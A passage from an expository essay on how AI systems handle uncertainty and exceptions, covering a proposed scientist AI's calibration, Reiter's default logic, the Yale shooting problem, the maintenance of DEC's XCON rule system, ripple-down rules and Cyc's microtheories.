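The designers handle doubtful cases with calibrated uncertainty, and with abstention when the uncertainty is large. They define a failure of caution as a case where the Predictor reports high confidence that the posterior doesn't support. With their tolerance set at 0.1, for example, the Predictor fails if it reports more than 0.95 when the posterior gives less than 0.9. They prove that such failures become rare with enough training, assuming the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people ask.

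This standard compares the Predictor with the posterior, not with the world. In the village without drips, the posterior is 0.99, so a Predictor that outputs 0.99 counts as perfectly cautious. Abstention has the same weakness, because the code that withholds risky or uncertain answers relies on the Predictor's own estimates and is unlikely to withhold an answer of 0.99. A separate question about harm might lead the Explainer to mention the missing drip, which is an advantage over MYCIN, but this isn't guaranteed.

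Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a network's quick answers can be "brittle out of distribution", meaning on inputs unlike the training data, and they intend the Explainer's slower reasoning to compensate. They also say a trained Predictor may stay overconfident on some rare questions, and compare this to an established theory that fails when an experiment reaches conditions nobody had tested. Their guarantee covers questions in proportion to how often people ask them, so it is weakest for the unusual cases on which expert systems failed.

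A program can detect some of these failures without relying on the posterior, by checking how surprising the data are under the leading hypothesis. If 99% of patients really recovered, the chance of five or more deaths among ten would be about one in 40 million, so the check would raise an alarm even if the program had no better hypothesis. It would not raise one for the first village patient, because nothing surprising would have happened yet. Adding a hypothesis called "something else" is hard because Bayes' rule requires the probability of the data under each hypothesis, and "something else" doesn't predict anything in particular.

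AI programs have traditionally struggled to identify the knowledge relevant to a problem, but King gives a reason to expect less trouble in science. Scientific problems are restricted in scope, so a system mostly needs to know a problem's direct scientific context. This is fair for a well-controlled experiment, because people have worked hard to keep other causes out. But a narrow scope protects a system only if something enforces it. Nothing enforced MYCIN's narrow scope, so it still answered the question about cholera.

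Recent language models vary in how well they detect the limits of their knowledge. In the 2025 tests, GPT-4.1-mini stopped when it ran out of knowledge about ancient Babylon, while Llama 4 Scout kept making things up. GPT-4.1 usually guessed when it lacked the name of a person's spouse.

These models' guesses show that a system can have plenty of common sense and still answer fluently when it lacks the relevant knowledge. They don't show that a Predictor would guess too, because none of these models was trained to approximate a posterior. The questions also covered only one kind of unfamiliarity, in which a fact or a name is missing. In the cholera case, every fact and name was familiar. A fair test of a Predictor would need many questions like that, from people who had not helped to build it.

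## How can a rule have exceptions?

Most everyday rules have exceptions. Some caused trouble because the builders of a knowledge base hadn't foreseen them. Nobody who worked on MYCIN, for example, had thought of a patient dying of fluid loss. Exceptions that everyone knows about, such as penguins not flying, also caused trouble, because in ordinary logic they contradict the general rule that all birds fly.

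### Birds, penguins and ordinary logic

Suppose an engineer enters three statements:

1. Every bird flies.
2. Every penguin is a bird.
3. No penguin flies.

These are consistent only if there are no penguins. Once someone adds that Tux is a penguin, the first two statements imply that Tux flies and the third implies that he doesn't. Any statement follows from this contradiction. For example, since Tux flies, either Tux flies or the moon is made of cheese. But Tux doesn't fly, so the moon is made of cheese.

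The engineer could change the first statement to "every bird that isn't a penguin flies", then also exclude ostriches, kiwis, chicks and birds with broken wings, but the list of exceptions never quite ends. Each exception also makes the rule harder to use, because the program must now prove that a sparrow has unbroken wings before it can conclude that the sparrow flies. McCarthy called this the qualification problem, and his example was the rule that turning the key starts a car.

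Exceptions are difficult to express in ordinary logic because it is monotonic, which means that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. If "Tweety is a bird" is enough to prove that Tweety flies, it is still enough after someone adds that Tweety is a penguin. In a nonmonotonic logic, a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion. Databases already worked this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003) gives the example of a system that finds no direct flight from Detroit to Bologna in its data and answers that there is none. Adding such a flight to the data would reverse the answer.

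### Reiter's defaults

Raymond Reiter, a Canadian computer scientist, worked out one of the first logics of this kind. For Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, a default conclusion is a belief that later observations may overturn. His rules have the form

α : M β / γ

where M means "it is consistent to assume". A program that has derived α, and can't derive that β is false, may conclude γ. In the rule for birds, β and γ are the same:

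bird(x) : M flies(x) / flies(x)

Suppose the program also has the strict rules that penguins are birds and that penguins don't fly. If it learns only that Tweety is a bird, nothing rules out that Tweety flies, so it concludes that he does. If it then learns that Tweety is a penguin, it can derive that he doesn't fly, so the default no longer applies and the program drops its earlier conclusion without a contradiction.

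Whether a default applies depends on what the program can't derive, and what it can derive depends on which defaults apply. Reiter dealt with this circularity by defining a whole set of conclusions at once, which he called an extension. An extension must contain the facts, the conclusion of every default that applies, and everything that follows from these by ordinary logic, but nothing that lacks support. To test a proposed extension, one uses it to decide which defaults are blocked, applies the others, and checks that the result is the same set.

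The penguin example works because "penguins don't fly" is a strict rule. If that rule is also a default, perhaps to allow for a penguin in an aeroplane, the program has one default for concluding that Tweety flies and another for concluding that he doesn't. Applying either default blocks the other, so there are two extensions. *On the Comparison of Theories* (Poole, 1985) proposed preferring the answer based on more specific knowledge. Since all penguins are birds, the penguin rule takes precedence. Reiter's original logic doesn't include this preference. Later versions let engineers rank the defaults, but this makes the logic considerably more complicated.

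### The Nixon diamond

Choosing the more specific rule doesn't always resolve a conflict. Quakers are typically pacifists, Republicans typically aren't, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Neither group contains the other, so neither rule is more specific, and there are two extensions, one in which Nixon is a pacifist and one in which he isn't.

A cautious program accepts only what is in every extension, so it concludes nothing about whether Nixon was a pacifist. That seems right for Nixon, but the same caution could leave a large knowledge base with very few conclusions. Reiter preferred to pick one extension and reason within it until new information forces a change. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, objected that there is no general procedure for isolating a single extension. The number of extensions can also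 grow very quickly, since twenty unrelated conflicts like Nixon's produce more than a million.

McCarthy's alternative, circumscription, keeps ordinary logic and adds the assumption that there are no more exceptions than necessary. The engineer writes "every bird that isn't abnormal flies". The program then considers only the possible worlds where removing anything from the set of abnormal things would contradict the stored assertions. Tux has to be abnormal, because he is a bird that doesn't fly. Nothing forces Tweety to be abnormal, so Tweety flies. The program accepts a conclusion if it holds in all of these worlds. Nixon is an abnormal Quaker in some of them and an abnormal Republican in others, so circumscription gives the same cautious answer as before.

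### A gun, a wait and a shot

Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, both at Yale, noticed that hardly anyone had checked whether these logics gave the intended answers to practical problems. They chose the frame problem, which nonmonotonic logic was supposed to have solved. The problem is how to state that most facts stay the same when something happens, without listing each one. For example, if John wakes up and eats breakfast, he is still awake afterwards. A program using ordinary logic can't derive this without an axiom that eating breakfast doesn't put people to sleep. Engineers have handled quite complex problems by writing such axioms, but a full description of one morning would need a huge number of them.

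McCarthy had proposed a single default instead, that facts persist through events unless something abnormal happens. Hanks and McDermott tried it on a tiny story with four axioms:

1. At the start, a certain person is alive.
2. After someone loads the gun, it is loaded.
3. If someone shoots the person with a loaded gun, the person dies. This is an exception to the rule that living people stay alive.
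4. Apart from exceptions, whatever is true before an event is true after it.

Someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots another person. The axioms include no effect of waiting. A program that works forward in time would assume that the gun stays loaded during the wait and conclude that the person who was shot dies. That death is the only exception in this history to the rule that facts stay the same.

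A program could also work backward. It first assumes that nothing abnormal happens at the last step, so the person survives the shot. By axiom 3, the gun can't have been loaded. It was loaded before the wait, so it must have become unloaded during it.

| History | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | Only exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun loaded | Dead | Life ends at the shot |
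| Unintended | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun unloaded | Alive | Gun unloads during the wait |

Each history has one exception that can't be removed, so circumscription allows both. The program can conclude only that the person is either alive or dead after the shot. Hanks and McDermott got the same two histories from Reiter's logic and from one that McDermott had developed. Unlike in Nixon's case, where two defaults conflicted, the conflict here came from applying a single sensible default at different moments.

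### The repairs

A revised version, *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection* (1987), drew so many replies that Baker and Ginsberg, in *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, wondered what another could add. Yoav Shoham proposed preferring histories in which exceptions happen as late as possible. This selects the intended history, because its exception, the death, comes after the wait. Vladimir Lifschitz changed circumscription so that users could specify the order in which to rule out exceptions, earliest first.

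Hanks and McDermott already knew of both proposals and were not satisfied. They pointed out that if years had passed before the shot, it would be reasonable to think the gun was no longer loaded. More importantly, the user has to know which conclusions are right before choosing the order. In their view, the ordering is the real theory of how to reason about time, and the logic is only a way to write it down. This is a strong objection to the original hope that one general addition to logic would handle exceptions in every subject. It is a weaker objection to Shoham's rule, which could still work well for predicting events.

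Baker and Ginsberg's solution was that whether a situation is abnormal should not depend on how it came about. Others, including Lifschitz, Hector Geffner and Hudson Turner, started from the observation that the unintended history seems wrong because nothing caused the gun to unload. They developed causal theories, in which every change needs a cause and waiting is not a cause of unloading.

Causal theories also need care. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a car whose engine runs if the ignition is on and the battery isn't dead. In ordinary logic, this is equivalent to saying that if the ignition is on and the engine isn't running, the battery is dead. The second form is useful to a mechanic, but in a prediction it allows a history in which turning the key makes the battery go dead. Turner avoided this in 1999 by writing causal rules that run only from cause to effect.

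### McDermott changes his mind

McDermott drew a more general lesson in "A Critique of Pure Reason" (1987), where he attacked the plan of first writing down what people know as axioms and only later working out how a program should use them. The plan assumes that much of thinking is deduction, and he had come to believe that little of it is. Someone who finds an empty soda cup and works out how it got there, for instance, is looking for an explanation rather than making a deduction. Reichgelt (1987) listed McDermott among the people who had held the position he was attacking.

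McCarthy replied in his *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), written while the essay was circulating, that logic was "the only game in town". Formal nonmonotonic reasoning was less than ten years old, and his group had already produced two solutions to the shooting problem. He also conceded that nobody had yet written down what people know in a form independent of its use, and that even toy worlds still posed serious unsolved problems.

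Hewitt (1986), in *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, found McDermott's critique somewhat superficial and saw inconsistency and conflict as the root of the trouble. Jon Doyle, who had worked with McDermott on nonmonotonic logic, agreed with most of the critique but not with its pessimism. In *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, Doyle (1987) described reasoning as something an agent does, well or badly. Two agents with the same beliefs can be "intelligent or stupid", depending on what they want and which conclusions they bother to draw. He argued that a default is a preference for making a particular assumption.

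McCarthy also offered to bet that anyone who invented another formalism for expressing common sense in a communicable form would end up reintroducing most of logic. Language models work without axioms, so logic was not the only option. But they don't quite settle the bet, because their weights don't express what they have learned in a communicable form.

### Why defaults are expensive

Unlike a proof in ordinary logic, which is valid whatever else is in the knowledge base, a default conclusion is valid only if nothing there blocks it. In principle, any new assertion could therefore affect any earlier default conclusion.

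To find out whether some extension contains a given conclusion, a program must choose a suitable combination of defaults and check that their assumptions are consistent with everything else. Checking consistency is NP-hard on its own, and choosing the combination adds a second source of difficulty. In 1992, the computer scientist Georg Gottlob proved that, even when the statements contain no variables, the whole task is among the hardest in a class called Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP.

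Default reasoning therefore has no efficient general method unless P equals NP. In Reiter's full logic, where variables range over all things, no program can even list every default conclusion. These results concern the worst case, and many practical sets of defaults are much easier to reason with. The results explain why people who built working systems limited the kinds of defaults they allowed or did without defaults.

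### Defaults in working systems

Most assertions in Cyc are "default true", meaning they hold unless the system finds a reason to the contrary. A smaller number are true without exception. An engineer could enter "birds fly" without first listing the flightless ones, and add penguins later without rewriting the rule. This saves work in a knowledge base that people build over decades, but the system can still misapply a rule if nobody has entered the relevant exception.

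Answer set programming, which grew out of work by Michael Gelfond and Lifschitz in 1988, restricts the language instead. A typical rule is

`flies(X) :- bird(X), not abnormal(X).`

Here `not` means that the program can't derive that X is abnormal. Each stable set of conclusions is an answer set, the counterpart of an extension, and Nixon's case has two. Programmers use this ambiguity to solve problems such as scheduling. They describe the problem so that each answer set is one valid schedule, and a solver searches for one. Engineers have used the method to plan manoeuvres for the Space Shuttle's steering jets, to assemble teams of workers at the Italian port of Gioia Tauro, and to configure railway equipment at Siemens. The language came out of default logic and has succeeded on these problems, but they have clear rules and few of them call for common sense.

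The designers of the Web Ontology Language (OWL) left defaults out. OWL is a standard language for publishing ontologies on the web, where any site may hold only part of the facts, so a program shouldn't treat a missing fact as false. If an engineer enters the three bird statements in OWL, the software will report that the class of penguins must be empty. The usual workaround is to define flying birds as a separate class and decide for each kind of bird whether it belongs there.

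Defaults work better in tax law, because statutes are full of exceptions and usually state which provision takes precedence. Section 121 of the American tax code, for example, lets people who sell their home exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from their taxable income, but certain couples can exclude up to $500,000. Catala, a programming language from the French research institute Inria, lets lawyers and programmers write such a rule next to the legal text and attach the exception to it. Mélès's *Logique et linguistique de l'informatisation du droit* analyses these exceptions as default reasoning with priorities. If two exceptions of equal rank apply and give different amounts, the program stops with an error, so a conflict like Nixon's would go back to a lawyer. When Catala's designers translated the French rules on family benefits into Catala, they found a bug in the official program.

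People can easily overstate how widely governments rely on Catala. The documentation for version 1.1.0, Inria's *catala*, describes the language as still a research project with an unstable compiler. Its official introduction advises caution about automating any law other than taxes and social benefits. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* reports that the French tax authority adopted a new compiler for its income tax program, but that compiler was Mlang, a different tool.

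### Defaults and conditional probabilities

The penguin exception is simpler to treat with probability. Suppose 90% of birds fly and no penguins do. The probability that Tweety flies is then 0.9 given that he is a bird and 0 given that he is a penguin. The same model can include both probabilities, and neither changes when we learn what kind of bird Tweety is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, probabilistic methods had become practical and clearly preferable for many uses by the end of the 1980s.

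With probabilities, a program can also calculate how risks add up. Suppose it applies 100 independent defaults, each right 99% of the time. In default logic it may conclude that all 100 hold, although the chance of that is only about 37%.

Probabilities also make the shooting story easy. Suppose a gun stays loaded through a wait with probability 0.99, and a shot from a loaded gun kills with probability 0.999. The person then dies with probability of about 0.99, and most of the remaining probability goes to the unintended history, in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait. If the person turns out to be alive, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the gun was unloaded from 0.01 to about 0.91. The same numbers work for both prediction and explanation, whereas critics had complained that the causal theories explained events poorly. But the modeller still had to supply the probabilities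 linking earlier events to later ones and assume that nothing else mattered, and Bayesian networks organise such assumptions.

Some defaults are based on the harm a mistake could do rather than on probability. People learn to treat every gun as loaded, although most guns they come across may not be, because a mistake could kill someone. This is a default in Doyle's sense, a preference for an assumption. In a probabilistic system, someone has to state the harm separately from the probability.

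Nixon's case is still a problem because one must decide which group to count, which statisticians call choosing a reference class. A town could have 1,000 Quakers, 90% of them pacifists, and 10,000 Republicans, 10% of them pacifists, with 100 people in both groups. Those percentages would be the same whether all 100 were pacifists or none were. The most specific class is the natural one to use, but Nixon was also a Californian, a lawyer and a Navy veteran, and with enough such details the class contains only him. The same problem arises with birds. Most species fly, but the more than 20 billion farmed chickens barely do, so the probability that a bird flies depends on whether one counts species or individuals.

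A scientist AI's Predictor could learn from data how the probability of flying changes with the kind of bird. The sentence "birds fly" would need care as a statement-variable, because it is true if it means most birds but false if it means all. The problem of choosing a reference class would remain, and in the causal model it becomes the problem of choosing which variables are parents of Nixon's pacifism. The preference for short programs determines that choice when the data don't.

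Suppose the system has no data on people who are both Quakers and Republicans. One theory is that only religion matters, which gives a 0.9 probability that such a person is a pacifist. Another is that only party matters, which gives 0.1. If the two theories are equally probable, the average is 0.5. The system would also report 0.5 if it had data on thousands of Quaker Republicans and half of them were pacifists. Finding one pacifist Quaker Republican would raise the first estimate to 0.82 but hardly change the second. A user could tell the two cases apart if the Explainer listed the competing theories next to the number.

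## Why did DEC's XCON become so hard to change?

An engineer can often write down a new exception to a rule in a few minutes. Finding out what else the change affects takes longer, and it gets harder as the rules multiply. XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used from 1980 to plan the assembly of its computers, is a useful example because it was a commercial success and DEC kept changing it for years.

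### From a sales order to a computer

DEC let customers choose the parts of a VAX computer almost freely. The first model had 420 supported components, and a typical system used about 90. About a fifth of orders left out something essential, such as a cable or a cabinet. People called technical editors checked each order for parts that wouldn't work together and drew diagrams for the technicians who assembled the machine. DEC tried several times to automate the job with ordinary software and failed.

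In December 1978 John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University (not the Drew McDermott of the shooting problem) began a rule-based program for the task. He called it R1, and DEC later renamed it XCON. As McDermott explains in *R1* (1980), the program had a database of components, a memory for rules and a working memory. The working memory held the current state of the job: the order, the parts already placed and the name of the current subtask. The program then repeated a short cycle:

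1. Match: find every rule whose conditions hold in the working memory.
2. Choose: pick one of them. If one rule matches everything another does and more besides, pick the more specific one.
3. Fire: carry out the rule's actions, which change the working memory.

An average order took 1,056 rule firings and two and a half minutes of computing. At each step about three rules could plausibly come next. Except when sequencing certain circuit boards, the program never had to undo a step, because the rules contained enough knowledge to place each part correctly the first time.

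In autumn 1979 six experts checked the program's plans for 50 real orders and found 12 mistakes, nearly all in details finer than people normally planned. DEC's factories started using it in January 1980, and McDermott's *The Formative Years* (1981) reports that the next months disappointed many people. DEC had expected at least 90% of the plans to be right, but from May to December factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The problems fell fairly evenly into five classes: wrong component descriptions, wrong rules, missing rules, mistakes in the data typed in, and false alarms. The first three were gaps or errors in the program itself, and they affected roughly 24% of orders. The 50 test orders had been too few to reveal most of them.

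The program did get much better. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that by 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98% accuracy and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year. University of Auckland's *Configuring the Computer System*, which draws on Barker and O'Connor's *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (1989), puts the saving at about $40 million a year. The $40 million is DEC's own figure for the cost of mistakes it no longer made, so it probably doesn't subtract the cost of maintaining XCON.

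### How a correct rule can break another

Suppose a toy version of XCON has two rules about power:

1. If a cabinet has no power supply, add a standard one.
2. If a cabinet has no power supply and a disk drive is waiting to go into it, add a large one.

An order comes in for one cabinet and one disk drive. Both rules match, and the program picks the more specific one. The cabinet gets a large power supply, which is right because the drive needs the extra power.

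Later an engineer learns that drives with removable disks belong at the top of the cabinet, where people can reach them. The engineer wants to fill that space before a power supply takes it, and adds a third rule:

3. If a cabinet has no power supply, a disk drive is waiting to go into it and the top space is free, put the drive in the top space.

On the same order, all three rules now match, and rule 3 fires first because it is the most specific. The drive is then no longer waiting, so rule 2 stops matching. Rule 1 still matches, so the cabinet gets a standard supply that is too weak for the drive.

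Rule 3 puts drives in the right place, and an engineer who tested it would have seen that. The mistake is in the power supply, which depends on two rules that nobody changed. Once someone has traced the fault, they can easily fix it by making rule 2 also count drives that are already in the cabinet. But tracing it is harder than in an ordinary program, where the order of the steps is written down, because here the order follows from the conditions of all the rules together.

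DEC's engineers controlled the order in which rules fired mostly by adding conditions to them. The Auckland notes print an English version of one real rule, which puts a certain type of disk drive into a cabinet and has 14 conditions. Judging by the comments beside them, about six are there mainly to make the rule fire at the right time. For instance, one holds the rule back until the program has dealt with another kind of drive, and two check that the rule's task hasn't already been done. Most of the others are facts about drives, cables and cabinets. Another lists five VAX models that the rule doesn't apply to, so if DEC brought out a sixth such model, somebody had to remember to add it.

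Neumann (1988), in *Configuration Expert Systems*, blames this mixture of product facts and timing for much of XCON's trouble. Over the years, its developers had used various tricks to force rules to fire in the right order. In a language that favours specific rules, one obvious trick is to give a rule a condition it doesn't need. Some rules also served more than one situation, so an engineer who wanted to change a rule couldn't be sure of its original purpose. *A Modifiable Approach to Expert Systems Development* lists the same complaints about large rule-based programs in general: rules apply when they shouldn't, rules fire in the wrong order, and behaviour is hard to modify.

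### From 250 rules to 10,000

At first, XCON seemed easy to extend. When an expert pointed out a mistake, McDermott found the rule responsible, asked what was wrong with its conditions, and either corrected them or split the rule in two. The prototype could configure simple systems with 250 rules. Five months later, it had 750. This surprised McDermott because it meant that special situations needed twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

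By then the rules contained a lot of redundancy. In 1980 McDermott and three colleagues rewrote the program in a newer version of the rule language, which took about four person-months and cut the number of rules to 500. The team eliminated about 150 rules by finding better generalisations and simpler strategies. McDermott concluded that adding knowledge bit by bit is unavoidable in this kind of work but makes the program convoluted, and that it would probably need rewriting again.

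XCON gained 350 rules in the second half of 1980. Only about 100 supplied knowledge that the problem reports had shown to be missing. The other 250 gave the program abilities that people had put off or hadn't planned for when the work began. For example, a manager at one factory complained that the program added the missing parts to every incomplete order, when the factory's practice was to assemble what it could from the parts ordered and ask the customer about the rest. McDermott was pleased that the change made to address this, and another for customers with special requirements, left the existing rules almost untouched. That is fair evidence that rules can be added independently when there are several hundred of them and the person adding them knows them all.

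| Date | Rules |
|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 |
| September 1979 | 750 |
| June 1980, after the rewrite | 500 |
| December 1980 | 850 |
| November 1983 | 3,300 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |
| September 1988 | 10,129 |

The 1983 figure comes from *R1 Revisited*, a 1984 retrospective by McDermott and DEC's Judith Bachant, as summarised in KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*. By then XCON could configure every DEC system that sold in significant numbers, and it needed 5,500 component descriptions. Each new product line added components and special cases, and heavier use produced more error reports, which led to more rules. The last jump in the table is so steep that a change in what DEC counted as a rule may explain part of it.

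DEC also had to find people to maintain XCON. Its first maintenance group was to have 12 members, five of them working on the rules. Polit, who worked on AI at DEC, wrote in *R1 And Beyond* that the group needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before it could take over. Most members were not experts in AI, and none knew the rule language. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC later trained maintainers with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

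### Half the rules in a year

Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that XCON had 6,200 rules after seven years, and that about half of them changed every year. That is about 12 changed rules a day, assuming 250 working days in a year. They report that XCON still performed well enough but was getting harder to change.

XCON's 6,200 rules made about 19 million pairs, and any pair might interact. If half the rules changed in a year, three-quarters of those pairs would contain at least one changed rule. Most pairs were harmless, because a rule normally applied only during its own subtask. If the rules had been divided evenly among 100 subtasks, for example, only about 190,000 pairs would have belonged to the same subtask. But all the subtasks used the same working memory, so whatever one subtask left there could still affect the next.

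A crude comparison suggests that most of the work in changing XCON was figuring out how each change would affect the other rules, rather than writing the change down. At the Cyc team's early rate of 80 minutes a rule, two people working full time could write 3,100 rules in about a year. DEC had already planned for five people to work on XCON's rules in 1980, when there were fewer than a thousand.

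Most of the changes were probably made to keep up with new products rather than to correct mistakes. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) cites a DEC estimate that 40 to 50% of the program's product knowledge changed each year. DEC kept bringing out new machines and options, so even perfectly accurate rules would have gone out of date almost as fast.

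### RIME and the move away from rules

DEC responded by designing a new rule language, RIME, and rewriting XCON in it. Neumann describes three additions. First, engineers assigned each rule to a "problem space" for one subtask. Second, they could give a problem space a standard method, such as proposing possible steps, eliminating the unsuitable ones, applying one of the rest and then reviewing the goal. RIME supplied the rules that kept these stages in order, so engineers no longer needed extra conditions for this. Third, templates limited the forms a rule could take, so that different people's rules would look alike.

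In the toy example, a program written using RIME's method would have proposed both placing the drive and adding a supply, and compared them before doing either. An engineer would still have had to write down that the choice of supply depends on the drive, but would have had an obvious place to do it. Soloway and colleagues assessed how much easier the new version might be to maintain, but DEC was still writing it, so they couldn't judge its upkeep over several years.

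At the speed of the 1980 rewrite, a rough estimate is that rewriting 6,200 rules would have taken almost three person-years. About half of the rules would have changed each year during that work. Middlesex University says only that XCON needed expensive rewriting to restore its operation.

Other companies stopped using rules as the main way to store product knowledge. *A Short History of Configuration Technologies* explains the alternative with an example. A rule might tell the program to set y to 9 if x is 10. A model-based configurator stores only the constraint that x must be greater than y, and a separate general procedure finds values that satisfy it. Since the constraint doesn't specify an order of steps, changing it doesn't disrupt one.

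Wright and colleagues built such a system, PROSE, for telephone equipment at AT&T. In one type of shelf, two kinds of circuit pack share seven slots, so the knowledge base limits the number of one kind to seven minus the number of the other. PROSE used the same statements to design configurations and to check ones that customers had designed themselves. Rules like XCON's could not easily do both because they were written as steps in a procedure. The language also detected many inconsistencies before the program ran. Product experts could read most of the statements with a little help and took part in inspecting them.

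Some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast as DEC's, and Wright and colleagues report that PROSE kept up. This suggests that XCON's rules, and not just DEC's changing products, made it hard to change. The evidence is limited because the team was describing its own new system, which had not yet been through seven years of changes. The pace was also still a problem for PROSE's engineers, who complained that they had no control over when products changed and had to have each new feature ready when the salespeople needed it.

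### Attaching a correction to a case

An expert system that interpreted thyroid tests at the Garvan Institute in Sydney also became hard to change, although the medicine changed far more slowly than DEC's catalogue. One rule grew to four times its original size during maintenance, as engineers added conditions to correct its reports on new cases while keeping the old reports right. Paul Compton, who worked on the system, came to think that experts justify a conclusion in the context of a particular case rather than report general rules, and that they leave out whatever the context makes obvious.

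Ripple-down rules, the method he and his colleagues developed, keep the context. In a simplified thyroid program, the first rule reports an underactive thyroid if the level of a hormone called TSH is high. The program stores this rule together with the patient who prompted it, Ann. The next patient, Bob, also has high TSH, but he started taking thyroid tablets two weeks ago, so the report should say that it is too early to judge the dose. The program shows the expert both cases, and the expert picks a feature that distinguishes them: Bob began treatment in the past six weeks. That feature becomes the condition of a new rule, which the program attaches to the first as an exception.

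The program checks the exception only after the first rule has matched, and the exception can't alter Ann's report because she takes no tablets. So the expert doesn't need to read or understand the other rules. But an engineer adding a rule to 6,200 ordinary ones might have to consider all of them first.

The protection covers only the stored cases, so the exception could still spoil the report of an earlier patient whose case nobody stored. Experts may also have to enter the same exception separately under many different rules. Even so, people found the method useful well beyond medicine. *The Pacific Knowledge Acquisition Workshop 2004* (Kang, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2004) includes papers that apply it to conversational programs, simulated football and a busy call centre.

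A method that preserves past answers would have suited XCON less well. Preserving a correct thyroid report from last year makes sense because it is normally still correct. But many of DEC's old configurations used parts that the company had since replaced, so the method would have preserved mistakes.

### Upkeep without rules

The scientist AI's Predictor would have no rules that could fire in the wrong order. Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whatever order the data arrive in, and it determines how much one more record should change each probability. An ideal Predictor would therefore not have the problem in the toy example.

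Putting dates in the statements would also remove some of this work. XCON's rules described whatever DEC was selling at the time, so engineers had to edit them when the catalogue changed. The scientist AI's training data would instead record that DEC listed a certain cabinet in its 1985 catalogue. That would still be true in 1986, and the new catalogue would be added as another record. The system would still need the newest records to answer questions about current products, either through further training or in the context given with a question.

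The code that prepares the data is more exposed to XCON's problem. Contextualization has to sort records into factual observations and communication acts, and programmers would probably write at least some of the sorting as rules with exceptions. Suppose the code treats instrument readings in journal articles as observations unless the journal has retracted the article. Someone then adds a rule that readings from certified laboratories are observations, and the code applies it last, overriding the exception for retractions. Readings from a certified laboratory now enter the data as fact even if the journal has retracted the article. Bengio and colleagues propose filing doubtful cases as communication acts, but that wouldn't prevent this error because the rules don't classify these readings as doubtful.

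Labels for sources also need maintenance. Journals merge, websites change owners, and laboratories lose their certification. After correcting a wrong label in the data, the builders also have to retrain the network, or at least train it further, because it has already learned from the error.

DEC's engineers could correct one of XCON's 6,200 rules without changing the others, even if they couldn't always predict the effect. But further training can change any of a neural network's weights, and so any of its answers. Suppose an old Predictor answers 9,500 of 10,000 test questions well and a retrained one answers 9,600 well. The retrained one could still fail on as many as 400 questions that the old one answered well. Users who relied on those 400 answers would be worse off, and the average score wouldn't show it. Bengio and colleagues' design paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't show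 how often this would happen.

As in ripple-down rules, the builders could store every case that prompted a correction, then rerun them all after each round of training. This would reveal many newly wrong answers before users saw them. But if a stored case failed, the builders could not fix it by adding an exception that applied only to similar cases. They would have to change the data or the training and rerun every case.

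## How did Cyc live with statements that contradict each other?

In a knowledge base that uses ordinary logic, any statement follows from a single pair of contradictory assertions, as in the earlier example of Tux the penguin, who both flew and didn't fly. Logicians call this explosion. An inference engine could then answer both yes and no to every question, which would make its answers worthless. Common sense is full of statements that contradict each other unless engineers specify when each applies. Lenat gives the example that you can usually see people's noses, but in total darkness you can't see anything.

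Cyc was less fragile than this because it treated most assertions as defaults and compared the arguments for and against a conclusion. But comparing arguments takes time, and Cyc's builders wanted to do it as rarely as possible. Entering "either you can see noses or you can't" wouldn't help either. *Microtheories*, a paper on using Cyc in the humanities, points out that such a statement is always true, so nothing useful follows from it. The statement also leaves out who made each claim.

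### Sentences that are true in a context

At first, Cyc's engineers put every assertion into one common store. According to Lenat's *The Dimensions of Context-Space* (1998), this became harder as the store grew, and in 1989, when Cyc passed 100,000 rules, the engineers divided the store into hundreds of microtheories. R. V. Guha did most of the programming for this change and wrote his 1991 Stanford thesis about it.

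The basic relation is `ist(c, p)`, which means that sentence p is true in context c. In *Notes on Formalizing Context*, McCarthy illustrates it with two men called Holmes. In the Sherlock Holmes stories, Holmes is a detective who never married. In American legal history, Holmes is a Supreme Court justice who married once. These facts don't conflict because each holds only in its own context. A program can enter one context, reason there with plain sentences, and attach the context to its conclusion when it leaves.

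Contexts can also differ in how much they leave unsaid. In an email to McCarthy, *some very preliminary ideas on emotions and lifting*, Guha (1990) gives three levels of precision for describing Fred's happiness at his graduation. At the simplest level, the assertion is just that Fred is happy, and the context supplies what he is happy about.

A microtheory in Cyc consists of assertions and the assumptions under which they hold. It can inherit assertions from a more general microtheory. For example, a microtheory about baseball games inherits Cyc's assertions about sporting events, except where a more specific assertion overrides them. The most general microtheory should contain very little, because all the others inherit everything in it unchanged.

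Moving a statement from one context to another, which Cyc's builders call lifting, may require rewriting it. One of Lenat's examples is the Heaven's Gate cult, whose members believed that a UFO was hiding behind the comet Hale-Bopp. An engineer can enter that claim unchanged in a microtheory of the cult's beliefs. Lifting it into a microtheory of the *New York Times*'s editorial views changes it to "if the cult's beliefs are right, a UFO is hiding behind the comet".

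Another example starts in a microtheory about infantry combat, which assumes that everyone mentioned is a male soldier. Suppose it contains the rule "almost everyone over 30 has a wife". The lifted rule depends on which assumptions the new context shares:

| New context | Lifted rule |
|---|---|
| Military, but not assumed male | Almost every man over 30 has a wife |
| Assumed male, but not military | Almost every infantry soldier over 30 has a wife |
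| Neither | Almost every male infantry soldier over 30 has a wife |

### A question that needs two theories

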